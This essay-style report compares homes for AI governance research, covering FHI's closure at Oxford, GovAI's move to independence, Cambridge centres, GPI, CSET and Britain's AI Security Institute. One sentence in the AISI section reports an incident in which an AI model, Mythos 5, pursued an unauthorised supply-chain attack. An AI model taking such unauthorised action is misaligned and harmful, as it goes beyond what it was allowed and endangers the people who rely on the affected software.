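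In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. He had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur in describing how others would take the remark. The apology drew criticism, including from some FHI staff. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues. When his colleagues asked about FHI's future, the university would discuss it only with the director, Bostrom, who could not take part. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

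A few months later the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, found out in March 2024 that FHI was closing when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Competing explanations

Oxford has given no public reason for closing FHI. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that it had been a difficult decision and thanked the researchers for an important contribution (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). In its statement to Ough, the university added only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says that Oxford told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with it. Ough notes that the university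 has not contradicted this.

A shortage of administrators would explain much of what happened in 2020, when a small faculty had to support a group of about 40 people and process a large grant. It is a less convincing reason for closing FHI in 2024, when most of the staff had gone and there was much less to administer. Within four months of the closure, according to Ough, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which promised big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. The lab may be easier to run than FHI was, but its creation suggests that the faculty could make room for research on the future of AI if it liked the people and the plan.

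Sandberg described the final years as a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed administrative headwinds in the notice that replaced its website. Both accounts give specific details, and GovAI's departure lends them some support, since Sandberg says it left to escape the same restrictions. But both accounts come from FHI, and slow administration does not explain why somebody decided to stop the hiring altogether. The faculty's rules were evidently not fatal to every centre, because the Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and had a similar outlook, outlived FHI, though it too closed in July 2025. Ough considered it less eccentric than FHI and easier for academics to understand.

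FHI's own conduct probably made matters worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to manage it, wrote that FHI's uncooperativeness did it serious and constant harm. The incidents that people described to Ough were mostly petty. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These incidents would not justify closing an institute, but they might well make an overworked administrator less willing to do FHI the many favours it needed.

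Bostrom was partly responsible for this, as by all accounts he spent little time on relations with the faculty. Cotton-Barratt made the same criticism in his resignation letter, adding that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research first. The letter eventually reached the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but had set FHI back administratively by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political environment.

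Sandberg accepted much of this. He wrote that FHI had not invested enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He said it had also made several serious missteps by misjudging how other parts of the university would take a message, though he did not say what the messages were. He also thought FHI had kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than his complaints about the faculty, because he was criticising his own institute.

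FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what good work looked like. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. In its early years FHI needed academic grants, so it had to produce such papers anyway. Once Open Philanthropy funded it, FHI no longer needed such papers, and it lost one of the few things the philosophers had reason to respect. In an online discussion of the closure, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford, saying that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism and citing its proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists at universities recommend policies all the time. The reply seems right, and there is no evidence that the proposal bothered the faculty.

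FHI's critics have tended to attribute its closure to its reputation. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human existence, called its outlook a "noxious ideology". Cherwell mentioned the closure alongside Bostrom's email and the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a supporter of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to FHI. The dates are strong evidence against this explanation, since the freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became public. A participant in the online discussion, whom Oxford's reviewers had consulted about FHI's position before the email came out, said that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The scandals cannot have caused the freeze, but they could have made it harder to find FHI another home, and they may have influenced the decision on contracts in late 2023, whatever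 Oxford told Bostrom.

The most likely explanation is that FHI grew too large and too unusual for a small faculty, did little to keep the faculty's goodwill, and had few supporters in the university when the scandals came. This is a guess about motives, because the public record contains no minutes of the decision to freeze hiring, no findings from the review of FHI's position, and no account from anyone in the faculty of why the contracts ended. It also does not show whether the faculty or the wider university made the main decisions.

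### Advice for a successor

Sandberg ended his history with advice for founders of similar institutes. He recommended starting with the important topics and keeping both research and administration focused on them, even as the topics change. He thought long-lasting funding with few restrictions on subject was more useful than simply having a lot of money. The unspent grant supports his view, although that money was fairly flexible about subjects and the difficulty was in hiring. He also recommended choosing operations staff who are curious about the research and being willing to hire people without the usual credentials.

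Sandberg's advice about dealing with the university is harder to follow. He wanted a founder to shield eccentric researchers from its bureaucracy as far as possible, and also to pay attention to its politics. Bostrom shielded his researchers, but someone also has to attend to the politics, which takes time that a director who is also a leading researcher would rather spend on research. Sandberg suggested finding friendly people on the university's side who can explain the university and the institute to each other. A founder could also appoint a separate manager with real authority, as FHI's senior staff considered doing once the institute was in trouble.

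One of Sandberg's colleagues doubted that anyone could reproduce FHI by copying its organisation, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. That may be true, but having those people and that culture in 2020 did not protect FHI.

Sandberg was sad to see FHI go and believed that it could have achieved far more, but he took some consolation that it had not outlived its purpose. Organisations can lose sight of their mission and keep using money and talent that newer ones would use better. FHI aimed to show that neglected questions were worth studying and then hand them over to others. By 2024, AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits were working on many of the questions it had taken up early. This argument fits the closure in 2024 better than the halt to hiring in 2020, when FHI had a promising group of young researchers and the money to employ more.

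## Leaving a university: how the Centre for the Governance of AI became independent

GovAI left Oxford in 2021, while FHI stayed. They had the same main funder and for a time shared a building. FHI shrank and then closed, whereas GovAI grew from about ten people to sixty. But GovAI spent its first three years outside Oxford as part of another charity, and it now has about twice as many administrators as it had total staff when it relaunched.

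### From a Yale research group to two legal entities

The Yale research group began in 2016 and the Oxford programme in 2017. GovAI succeeded both in 2018. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, was a founding member of the Yale group.

While GovAI was part of Oxford, some of its funding did not go through the university. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2020) describes a $450,000 grant, made through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, that GovAI meant to use for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc.

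GovAI became independent of Oxford in June 2021, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The move took several months. In its review of 2021, GovAI said its staff had found a fiscal sponsor, restructured its management, built a new website and raised $3.8 million. Dafoe became president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel became acting director.

GovAI left its sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024. Its British company was incorporated on 7 August 2024, according to the official register (Companies House, *Company Overview for Centre for the Governance of AI (15883729)*). Some later summaries date GovAI's break with Oxford to 2023 or 2024, probably through confusion with its departure from Effective Ventures.

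GovAI and FHI still overlapped after 2021. At its relaunch, GovAI shared a building with FHI, and Garfinkel was both GovAI's acting director and the head of FHI's own AI governance team. Oxford also kept some control over who could take part. When GovAI announced that it was leaving, it expected Garfinkel and four others from FHI to play prominent roles, "pending university approval".

### Two accounts of the departure

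In its 2021 announcement, GovAI said it decided to leave Oxford because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both appointments, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his Oxford appointment. GovAI added that it had already considered setting up a nonprofit, particularly because it would have much less administrative overhead and could expand its activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

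Three years later, Sandberg gave a shorter explanation in his history of FHI. He wrote that the group had left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the philosophy faculty's administrators, and he did not mention Dafoe's new job.

Dafoe's job explains why GovAI had to make a decision in 2021, but not why it decided to leave. In principle, Oxford could have appointed another director, such as Garfinkel, who was already there and soon led GovAI anyway. GovAI has not said whether anyone proposed this. Staying would also have meant working under the hiring and fundraising freeze imposed on FHI in late 2020.

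GovAI's own statements support Sandberg's account more than the announcement first suggests. In its review of 2021, GovAI described greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and new programmes as a particularly significant result of leaving. The freeze had stopped both hiring and fundraising. GovAI did not mention the freeze, but it had reasons to be tactful, since some of its intended staff needed Oxford's permission to join. It thanked the university for having been an "excellent initial home". Sandberg was writing as FHI closed, when he had a grievance against the faculty and less reason to be tactful.

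Still, Sandberg's explanation is incomplete. There is no evidence that GovAI would have left that year if Dafoe had turned down the job or Oxford had let him hold both posts. GovAI also attributed the refusal to the university, not the faculty, and a university may reasonably hesitate to let an AI company's employee run a centre that studies AI companies. Most likely, the restrictions had already made leaving attractive, and Oxford's answer about Dafoe's post determined when GovAI left. Oxford has not published an account.

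### What a departing group has to replace

A group that leaves a university can take its ideas and any staff who want to come. Almost everything else belongs to the university.

A group leaving a university first needs a legal identity so that it can employ people, sign a lease and open a bank account. It can create a new organisation or join an existing charity. GovAI joined a charity in 2021 and created its own organisations in 2024. The parent, which GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) calls GovAI US, is an American public charity. It controls GovAI UK, a nonprofit company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders but has members who promise to pay a small sum if it fails. According to GovAI, this control ensures that both organisations pursue only purposes that US tax law treats as charitable.

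The new organisation also needs a board to take legal responsibility for it, as the university did before. In 2021 GovAI formed an advisory board with five members: Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the philosopher Toby Ord, then at FHI, and Helen Toner of CSET. In 2024 this became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Cotra left. GovAI vetted dozens of candidates and invited two people from its own circle: Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who had been a GovAI affiliate at the relaunch, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former manager, who now works at Cambridge.

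By November 2026 Ord was no longer listed as a director, leaving a board of four. The British company has its own board, which at the end of 2025 consisted of Ord and two GovAI employees. Most outside oversight therefore happens at the American parent.

Someone also has to receive grants, spend them as the funder intended and account for them. At Oxford, the university and the faculty did much of this. After GovAI left, it had to set up its own financial operations. It completed its first audit, of the 2024 accounts, in 2025.

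Payroll means deducting tax and arranging pensions every month, but visas can be harder. A British employer generally needs a government licence to sponsor a foreign researcher's work visa, and a researcher whose visa names the university as sponsor may need new permission before changing employer. Universities have both the licence and specialists who know the rules. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' and Strategic Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) lists a firm of immigration solicitors in Oxford among its advisers.

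Insurance is easy to overlook because a university usually arranges it centrally. British law requires most employers to insure against claims by staff who are injured or fall ill because of their work. An institute may also want cover for its directors, for travel and for claims over what it publishes. The need for premises is more obvious, but GovAI could put off finding its own by staying in the building it already used.

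A nonprofit cannot appoint professors or award doctorates, so GovAI works with people who hold posts or study for doctorates at universities. In May 2024, GovAI listed among its core researchers Robert Trager, who directed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia. Three other researchers were finishing doctorates, at Oxford, in Frankfurt and at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Such students already have their own supervisors and subjects, whereas FHI could choose its doctoral students from across Oxford. A researcher who wants a permanent academic career also gives up more by joining GovAI now than when it could offer an Oxford post.

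### Three years with a fiscal sponsor

GovAI's sponsor was a charity that Open Philanthropy had also used to pay for some of FHI's administration. The charity appears as the Centre for Effective Altruism in documents from 2021 and as Effective Ventures in later ones because it changed its name.

A fiscal sponsor receives a project's grants, employs its staff, signs its contracts and includes it in the sponsor's own accounts, often for a fee, while the project's director decides what work to do. For example, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, records in *Centre for the Governance of AI* a two-year grant of $2,537,600 to GovAI "via the Centre for Effective Altruism".

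Together with the $450,000 from 2020, this comes to $2,987,600, which matches the "nearly $3 million" that GovAI had received from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. So apparently none of the money Open Philanthropy had given to GovAI by name went through Oxford, although its large 2018 grant to FHI also covered AI governance.

Sponsorship let GovAI start quickly. At the relaunch, its team of ten included one operations manager, and it could already advertise for a chief of staff and research fellows. Without a sponsor, a group of that size would have had to build a finance and personnel department before it could hire many researchers.

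But sponsorship gave GovAI only partial independence. A charity's trustees are legally responsible for everything the charity does, so they cannot give up control of a project it sponsors. GovAI acknowledged on its website that it was under the authority of Effective Ventures' trustees. It had promised to follow its own advisory board's non-binding recommendations. If the trustees had blocked an appointment or refused to sign a lease, GovAI could have argued with them or looked for another sponsor. There is no public sign that the trustees ever did either, and GovAI called the sponsor's operational support "enormously helpful".

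A sponsored project is also exposed to its sponsor's problems. GovAI operated separately from Effective Ventures' other projects, but it was not a separate legal entity. If another project loses a lawsuit, the charity that holds every project's grants owes the damages.

GovAI described the arrangement as temporary, and it lasted about three years. To leave, GovAI had to repeat much of the work of 2021, moving staff, contracts and money to new organisations. It expected this to take significant staff time, and afterwards reported that the move had not disrupted its programmes. A group that joins a sponsor postpones the work of building an institution until it has more people to do it, but has to move twice.

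### New activities and new cities

At its relaunch, GovAI planned an annual conference, student research prizes and perhaps more policy advice. It also considered offering grants and scholarships, and said it would drop anything that did not seem to work. Policy advice and the fellowships grew the most. The prizes and grants are not among the main programmes in its annual reports from 2023 onwards.

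In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. It wanted to recruit from a larger pool of candidates and be closer to policymakers and other civil society groups. The new office also had room for fellows, visiting experts and events. GovAI expected the move to disrupt its staff's lives, and it gave up working alongside Oxford's researchers every day. It keeps some connection to Oxford through Trager, who still leads its work on international governance.

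GovAI approached Washington more slowly. In its report covering early 2024, it said it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there and perhaps set up a permanent team later, but it spent comparatively little time with American policymakers that year. A coordinator for a Washington fellowship joined in April 2025, and the first fellows started in October. For 2026, GovAI planned a larger summer fellowship and an office in the city for the fellows and its long-term researchers. The American parent makes it simpler to employ people there, and GovAI had predicted that leaving its sponsor would make it easier to build a presence in several countries.

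FHI offers a rough idea of what might have happened if GovAI had stayed, though some of FHI's problems were of its own making. Under the freeze, a team inside the philosophy faculty could hardly have grown sixfold, and an Oxford faculty would have had little reason to open an office in Washington. Independence was only one cause of GovAI's growth. Governments became much more interested in AI in 2023, which would have increased demand for GovAI's work wherever it was, but independence let it respond with new staff and offices.

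### Less administration, or its own administration

GovAI expected much lower administrative overhead outside Oxford, but its staff lists suggest that its administration has grown considerably. In May 2024, shortly before it left Effective Ventures, GovAI listed 17 researchers and eight other staff. In November 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 people, including 28 researchers, counting Garfinkel. Researchers' share of the team had fallen from two thirds to just under half.

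Going by their titles, 20 of the other 32 were administrators, working in operations, hiring, personnel, legal work and executive support. Seven managed, edited or advised on research and policy, and five worked on fellowships, community or communications. By the same count there were seven administrators in 2024, so their share of the team rose from 28% to 33%. The share of researchers fell by more than this, and the rise in administrators depends on how one reads a few job titles.

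| | Relaunch after leaving Oxford | May 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Effective Ventures | Effective Ventures | GovAI US and GovAI UK |
| People listed | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Administrators, judging by titles | 1 | 7 | 20 |

Part of the increase came from taking over the sponsor's work, which was one reason GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024. It has since hired a general counsel. According to its privacy policy, GovAI is now legally responsible for the personal data it holds, and for certain roles it may check a candidate's right to work, references and exposure to sanctions or export controls.

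The rest of the increase has more to do with growth. Five of the 20 administrators work on hiring or the systems behind it, and GovAI received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025. The London office also needs a manager. A centre at Oxford running the same programmes would have needed many of these people too.

The staff lists also leave out work that other organisations did for GovAI. Oxford's administrators handled contracts and grants without appearing on FHI's staff list, and Effective Ventures' staff did not appear on GovAI's. In 2023 GovAI spent $1.1 million of its $3.9 million on what it called overheads, but did not break the figure down, and its later reports use other categories. Nobody has published total administrative hours per researcher under the three arrangements, so it is impossible to say whether administration became more efficient.

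Administrative delays may matter more than the hours spent on administration. The best test would be to compare the time from an approved grant to a new researcher's first day before and after 2021, but GovAI has not published this either. It did report that its hiring rounds became substantially more efficient, and less of a strain on other staff, after it recruited a specialist to run them. One of its aims for 2025 was to reduce the operational burden on researchers, which is possible even if the total amount of administration rises.

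On this evidence, GovAI mostly brought administrative work under its own control and then took on more of it. When paperwork builds up, its director can hire another administrator, whereas FHI's director could not hire one for the faculty.

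## Other hosts: continuing university centres, policy centres and government institutes

Universities in general do not seem to be bad hosts for research on AI's long-term dangers, since the older centres at Cambridge did not run into the same trouble as FHI. Cambridge brought two of them into a larger institute in November 2023, at about the time that Oxford's philosophers decided to let FHI's last contracts lapse. Oxford also houses a governance group that was still growing in late 2025. But the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to FHI's old faculty and kept hiring there after FHI no longer could, has closed too.

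### Two centres at Cambridge

CSER began with even fewer resources than FHI. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced it in 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* (2013). Price then asked FHI about raising money together, and a first application went to the European Research Council in January 2013.

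The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counts among its achievements the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016 to study the nature, ethics and effects of AI. According to Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, provided core funding of £10 million over ten years. That is £1 million a year, about a third of the annual value of FHI's 2018 grant, but for more than three times as long. The grant fits Sandberg's advice to prefer long-lasting funding to a large sum.

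In 2023 CSER and CFI joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also includes a centre that develops AI. The vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, backed the institute in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023). There is no record of FHI having such support from the head of its university in its last years. The Cambridge institute is in the School of Arts and Humanities, so a humanities setting alone cannot explain why FHI closed.

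The Cambridge centres also run degree courses for their university, which FHI did not. By 2023 CFI's master's course in AI ethics was entering its fourth year, with students from technology companies, city councils and the health service. Courses bring in fees and give other academics a reason to want a centre to continue. CSaP's undated membership list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, names at least ten people, including one with an ordinary academic rank, an assistant professor of health security.

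The Cambridge centres, though, are much broader than an AI governance institute. CSER has studied how volcanoes could disrupt global communications, and CFI's subjects include feminist AI and the nature of consciousness. McAleese counted only three FTEs in non-technical AI safety at CSER. This breadth probably helps the centres within the university, since more colleagues share their interests. A donor who wants ten people working on AI treaties would get less of that work from Cambridge than the centres' size suggests.

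CSER and CFI were both still operating in 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity listed them on its website, which had news up to July. CSER has a new director, S. M. Amadae, according to a May item on the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* news page. The previous director had arrived from Columbia less than three years earlier. CFI has a new executive director, Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the institute's page *Dr Rachel Adams*.

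CFI's harder test, lasting beyond its ten-year grant, is only beginning. Counted from the centre's launch, the grant would have ended in October 2026. In *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge asks donors and companies to support the centre and names partner groups at Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reports in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the original plan also included a group at Oxford under Bostrom.

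### The AI Governance Initiative at Oxford

By May 2024, a month after FHI closed, Robert Trager was directing the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). AIGI is based at the Oxford Martin School, through which FHI had received its first funding. The School is part of Oxford's Social Sciences Division, whereas FHI was in the Faculty of Philosophy, which is part of the Humanities Division. AIGI is therefore in the same university as FHI was, but under different administrators.

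AIGI seems able to do several things that FHI found very hard. In autumn 2025 it took on two postdoctoral researchers and seven doctoral students and moved into an additional office, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). One of the postdocs had written a thesis on random graphs and the other on causal inference in quantum networks. These two posts are junior, whereas Sandberg's complaint was about senior posts for people from other disciplines. But AIGI also has a senior research fellow, Fazl Barez, who taught AIGI's first course in the Department of Engineering Science.

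AIGI also named 11 new affiliates that autumn, including a former banker, a statistician at the University of Toronto and a fellow at RAND, an American research organisation. Affiliates can contribute while working elsewhere, so the university does not have to find each of them a post. Toby Ord, who previously worked at FHI, is a senior researcher at AIGI.

AIGI is based in a university but also has contact with officials. Marta Ziosi, one of its staff, helped draft the EU code of practice on which GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair. India's technology ministry made an AIGI meeting in New Delhi an official preliminary event for the country's 2026 AI summit. AIGI's workshop on technical AI governance at a machine learning conference in Vancouver drew 80 submissions, and the head of the European AI Office spoke there.

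AIGI's newsletter is promotional, and AIGI does not say how many emails each appointment took. AIGI is also young, and FHI also grew for more than a decade before its troubles became serious. Still, AIGI makes it hard to argue that Oxford as a whole could not host this kind of work.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a closer comparison, because it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. Its researchers studied how to do the most good, and much of their early work was on longtermism. AI governance was a small part of their work, though GPI's founder, Hilary Greaves, co-wrote a 2024 paper with GovAI's Anderljung and others on how societies can adapt to advanced AI.

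GPI started in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the reference entry *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy later added two grants totalling £2,395,000, which it paid partly through the university and partly through Effective Ventures, the charity that sponsored GovAI.

GPI had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021 and had grown continuously since it opened, according to *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*. By then the freeze on FHI had lasted about a year. GPI was in the same faculty and kept recruiting, so the general pause in hiring during the pandemic, which some people have blamed for FHI's freeze, does not explain it. The freeze must have been about FHI in particular, or at least about something that FHI had and GPI did not.

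GPI also differed in how it handled disciplines. The Global Priorities Institute's job advertisement *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* offered a post that was legally in the philosophy faculty but based in Manor Road, where Oxford's economists work. GPI ran the post in partnership with the Department of Economics, so an economist there would have had colleagues able to judge the work without leaving it to the philosophers alone. The post offered four years and a salary between £41,526 and £49,553, which shows what a university centre could offer an experienced researcher at the time.

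GPI also did well at conventional academic work. Its researchers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and its economics trainees went on to 14 places at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. This did not secure GPI's future at Oxford, which suggests that an institute there needs more than good conventional academic work to last.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. It replaced its website with a history and a list of publications, and gave no reason for closing. Oxford does not appear to have given one either, but there are a few clues. GPI's director, Eva Vivalt, had resigned for personal reasons, leaving an acting director in charge. She had acknowledged that money was harder to find than before, but denied that GPI depended on Open Philanthropy as heavily as people assumed. She also thought the subject had matured, because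 most research on it was by then happening at other institutions.

Any of these, or a decision by the faculty, might have led to the closure. A research institute on fixed-term contracts can close without a dramatic cause, because the contracts end if nobody raises the next round of money or wants to be director. I would not count GPI as a second case of a faculty stifling an institute, but it does not show that the faculty could keep one open either.

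FHI, GPI and CFI all relied on grants that would eventually have to be replaced, though CFI's ten years of funding gave it far longer to prepare than FHI's three-year grant from 2018. Only FHI was subject to a freeze, so the English centres' experience points to a problem with temporary funding rather than with universities in general.

### A policy centre inside a university

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is in the same legal position as FHI was. The university is the employer, so CSET's director can choose a candidate but cannot hire anyone without Georgetown. But CSET is in the Walsh School of Foreign Service, which trains diplomats and officials, and a researcher who writes memos for Congress is a normal colleague there. At Oxford, a philosopher on an appointment panel might reasonably have questioned whether such a researcher belonged in the faculty.

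Georgetown also supplies students who want to work in policy and live near the agencies they hope to join. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, a list of people on a Washington-oriented fellowship, includes a master's student in foreign service at Georgetown who had interned at CSET, tracking American AI legislation and Chinese technology. Such students give CSET capable help and leave with experience that employers in Washington understand. The university's name also helps, because Georgetown is familiar even to legislators' aides who have never heard of CSET.

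CSET's founding grant was $11 million a year, compared with about $4 million a year for FHI's 2018 grant. CSET had its money from the start, so it could plan its administration around it. It did not have to depend on contracts from agencies or companies, which would have let them choose many of its research questions. It also had five years to build a reputation before it needed other funders.

The protection was temporary and came from a single foundation. The five years ended in about 2024 and CSET is still operating, but housing a centre does not commit a university to funding it. If the money stopped, Georgetown would have to decide whether to pay for policy research from its own budget.

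### Leaving a nonprofit

Some institutes began inside a nonprofit that already had its own board and payroll. They were not part of a university faculty, so they left their hosts for reasons other than getting away from one.

The best-explained case is Arq, a new foundation in Europe led by Max Reddel. Until 2026 its staff made up the advanced AI programme of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that also works on neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. The programme had become a large part of CFG over two years. CFG explained in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that preparing for highly capable AI had become a mainstream concern in the European institutions, and that such a fast-moving field deserved its own organisation.

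The GovAI group itself decided to leave its host, whereas CFG's board decided to let its group become independent. Arq will be financially and operationally separate from CFG. CFG did not say what the programme had been unable to do within a larger think tank, which is what other boards would find most useful to know. One likely problem is that a single board had trouble overseeing both a fast-growing AI team and several smaller programmes on quite different technologies. CFG said it would keep working on AI, so the two may seek money from the same funders and meetings with the same officials.

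The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also studies unrelated subjects such as animal welfare. Having its own name probably helps when it talks to American officials about computer chips. IAPS can also recruit for its own purposes. In 2025 it had 27 fellows, including a former British Treasury official, two people who had worked at the American aid agency USAID, and GPI's former head of research operations.

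The Institute for Law and AI was previously the Legal Priorities Project, whose researchers studied how law could protect future generations from many kinds of danger. It narrowed its subject to AI and changed its name to match. Unlike Arq, it mainly changed its research agenda rather than leaving a parent organisation.

In all three, a group that had started with a broad mission ended up with an organisation devoted to AI. This makes the organisation's purpose easier to explain to a donor or a minister, but it also removes a source of support. Arq, for example, can no longer rely on CFG's other programmes if interest in AI policy falls.

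### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was still a small task force in September 2023, when it reported on its first 11 weeks. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, and AISI says it now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By comparison, GovAI, which has grown quickly for a charity, has 60 people in all.

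Money is part of the explanation. AISI's 2025 job advertisements put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, which is less than an AI company pays but far more than GPI offered its economist. AISI also has substantial computing resources and helped set up what was then Britain's fastest supercomputer. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 outside projects on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from a fund that had reached £27 million with its partners' contributions.

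AISI also has what it calls priority access to the leading models. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Companies let some nonprofits test unreleased models too, but a government can offer more in return, such as intelligence about threats. It is also harder to refuse, because a company that turns it down may expect ministers to consider a law.

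AISI has limited authority over companies. Its arrangements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft are partnerships, which the companies can leave. The European AI Office has more authority because it applies a binding law. However, AISI can act on behalf of a state, including by making international agreements, on which GovAI could only advise. AISI has agreed with the United States to test models jointly and exchange staff, and it has also made agreements with Australia and Germany.

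These advantages come with limits on what staff can say. British civil servants must serve the government of the day impartially, so an AISI researcher who thinks the government's AI policy is reckless can argue the point internally or resign, while a researcher at GovAI or Cambridge can publish the criticism. AISI can still publish embarrassing information about itself when this doesn't involve criticising a minister. In October 2026, for example, it published an investigation of an incident of its own, in which an AI model, Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one made through software that others rely on).

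Ministers can also change what a government institute works on. AISI began under a Conservative government and survived Labour's victory in 2024, but in 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute lost the word "safety" the same year under a new administration. An international group of such bodies now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that could describe almost any agenda. People who joined AISI to work on catastrophic risks may be content with the British change, since the institute still tests for those risks, but they had no vote on it and the next change could be one they oppose.

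### The hosts compared

Each entry below is based on one or two organisations, too few to show what usually happens under that type of host.

| | University centre | Policy centre in a university | Independent institute | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of hiring | Slow at FHI; steady at GPI | Georgetown employs CSET's staff; no public record of delays | GovAI grew from 10 people to 60 in about five years | AISI had over 30 researchers within a year |
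| Job security | Two or three years at FHI; four in a GPI post | CSET began with five years of income | One-year posts for GovAI's research scholars | AISI survived a change of governing party |
| Freedom of topic | Very wide at CFI | CSET concentrates on security and technology | Arq can devote itself to advanced AI | Ministers narrowed AISI's remit in 2025 |
| Academic standing | High at GPI, by its journals and placements | CSET has Georgetown's name but writes for officials | GovAI relies on affiliates with university posts | AISI recruited Oxford and Cambridge professors |
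| Access to decision-makers | AIGI helped to draft the EU code | CSET works close to Congress | GovAI supplied a vice-chair for the EU code | AISI is inside a ministry |
| Main cause of failure | FHI lost its faculty's support | None yet; CSET's early reliance on one funder was a risk | Loss of a funder, as when the FTX Future Fund collapsed | A change of policy, as with the American institute |

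## Recruitment and training

FHI and GovAI looked for similar people but chose them differently. Oxford faculty panels judged FHI's candidates largely on their academic careers, whereas GovAI gives applicants a piece of work to do and judges the result. GovAI and several other fellowships also train far more newcomers than they could employ, and there is very little evidence of how much difference the training makes.

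### Panels and work tests

FHI's hiring panels favoured people with conventional academic careers, which to Sandberg meant something like a postdoctoral post at an elite university. A young philosopher with two papers in good journals could do well, but a civil servant who had spent ten years on arms control and published nothing would probably have had no chance. FHI mostly could not hire senior economists either, however good their records.

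A few people entered the field by volunteering for office work, a route open only to those who can afford to work unpaid. Carrick Flynn had a law degree from Yale when he volunteered for what Bostrom called the lowest-level office tasks, and he was at FHI when it launched its Governance of AI Program in 2017.

FHI also did much of its selection after hiring. Its short contracts let it hire people who might not work out, and Sandberg guessed that it later offered extensions to about 30% of them. Working with someone for two years reveals much more than an interview, but it is a slow and expensive test, and those who were not kept on had to find new jobs.

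GovAI chooses its fellows through an open call. According to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, applicants first send a written submission. Those who pass take an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, then a paid work test at home, and finally a remote interview. GovAI looks for clear writing, strong reasoning, useful knowledge and good judgement about which research directions are worth pursuing. It has no strict degree requirements, so civil servants can compete with philosophers. Paying for the work test helps applicants who cannot give up a day's wages.

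This method excludes people too. Someone who thinks deeply but slowly may fail a 20-minute test that a quick graduate passes. A remote written test is also less informative now that a language model can produce a competent policy memo. GovAI counts "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance" as part of team fit, so a good economist who sees AI as one of several interesting subjects may lose out to someone more committed. FHI's outside panellists had no reason to care about this commitment. The panellists may have turned away useful candidates, but they also made it harder for FHI to hire only people who already agreed with it.

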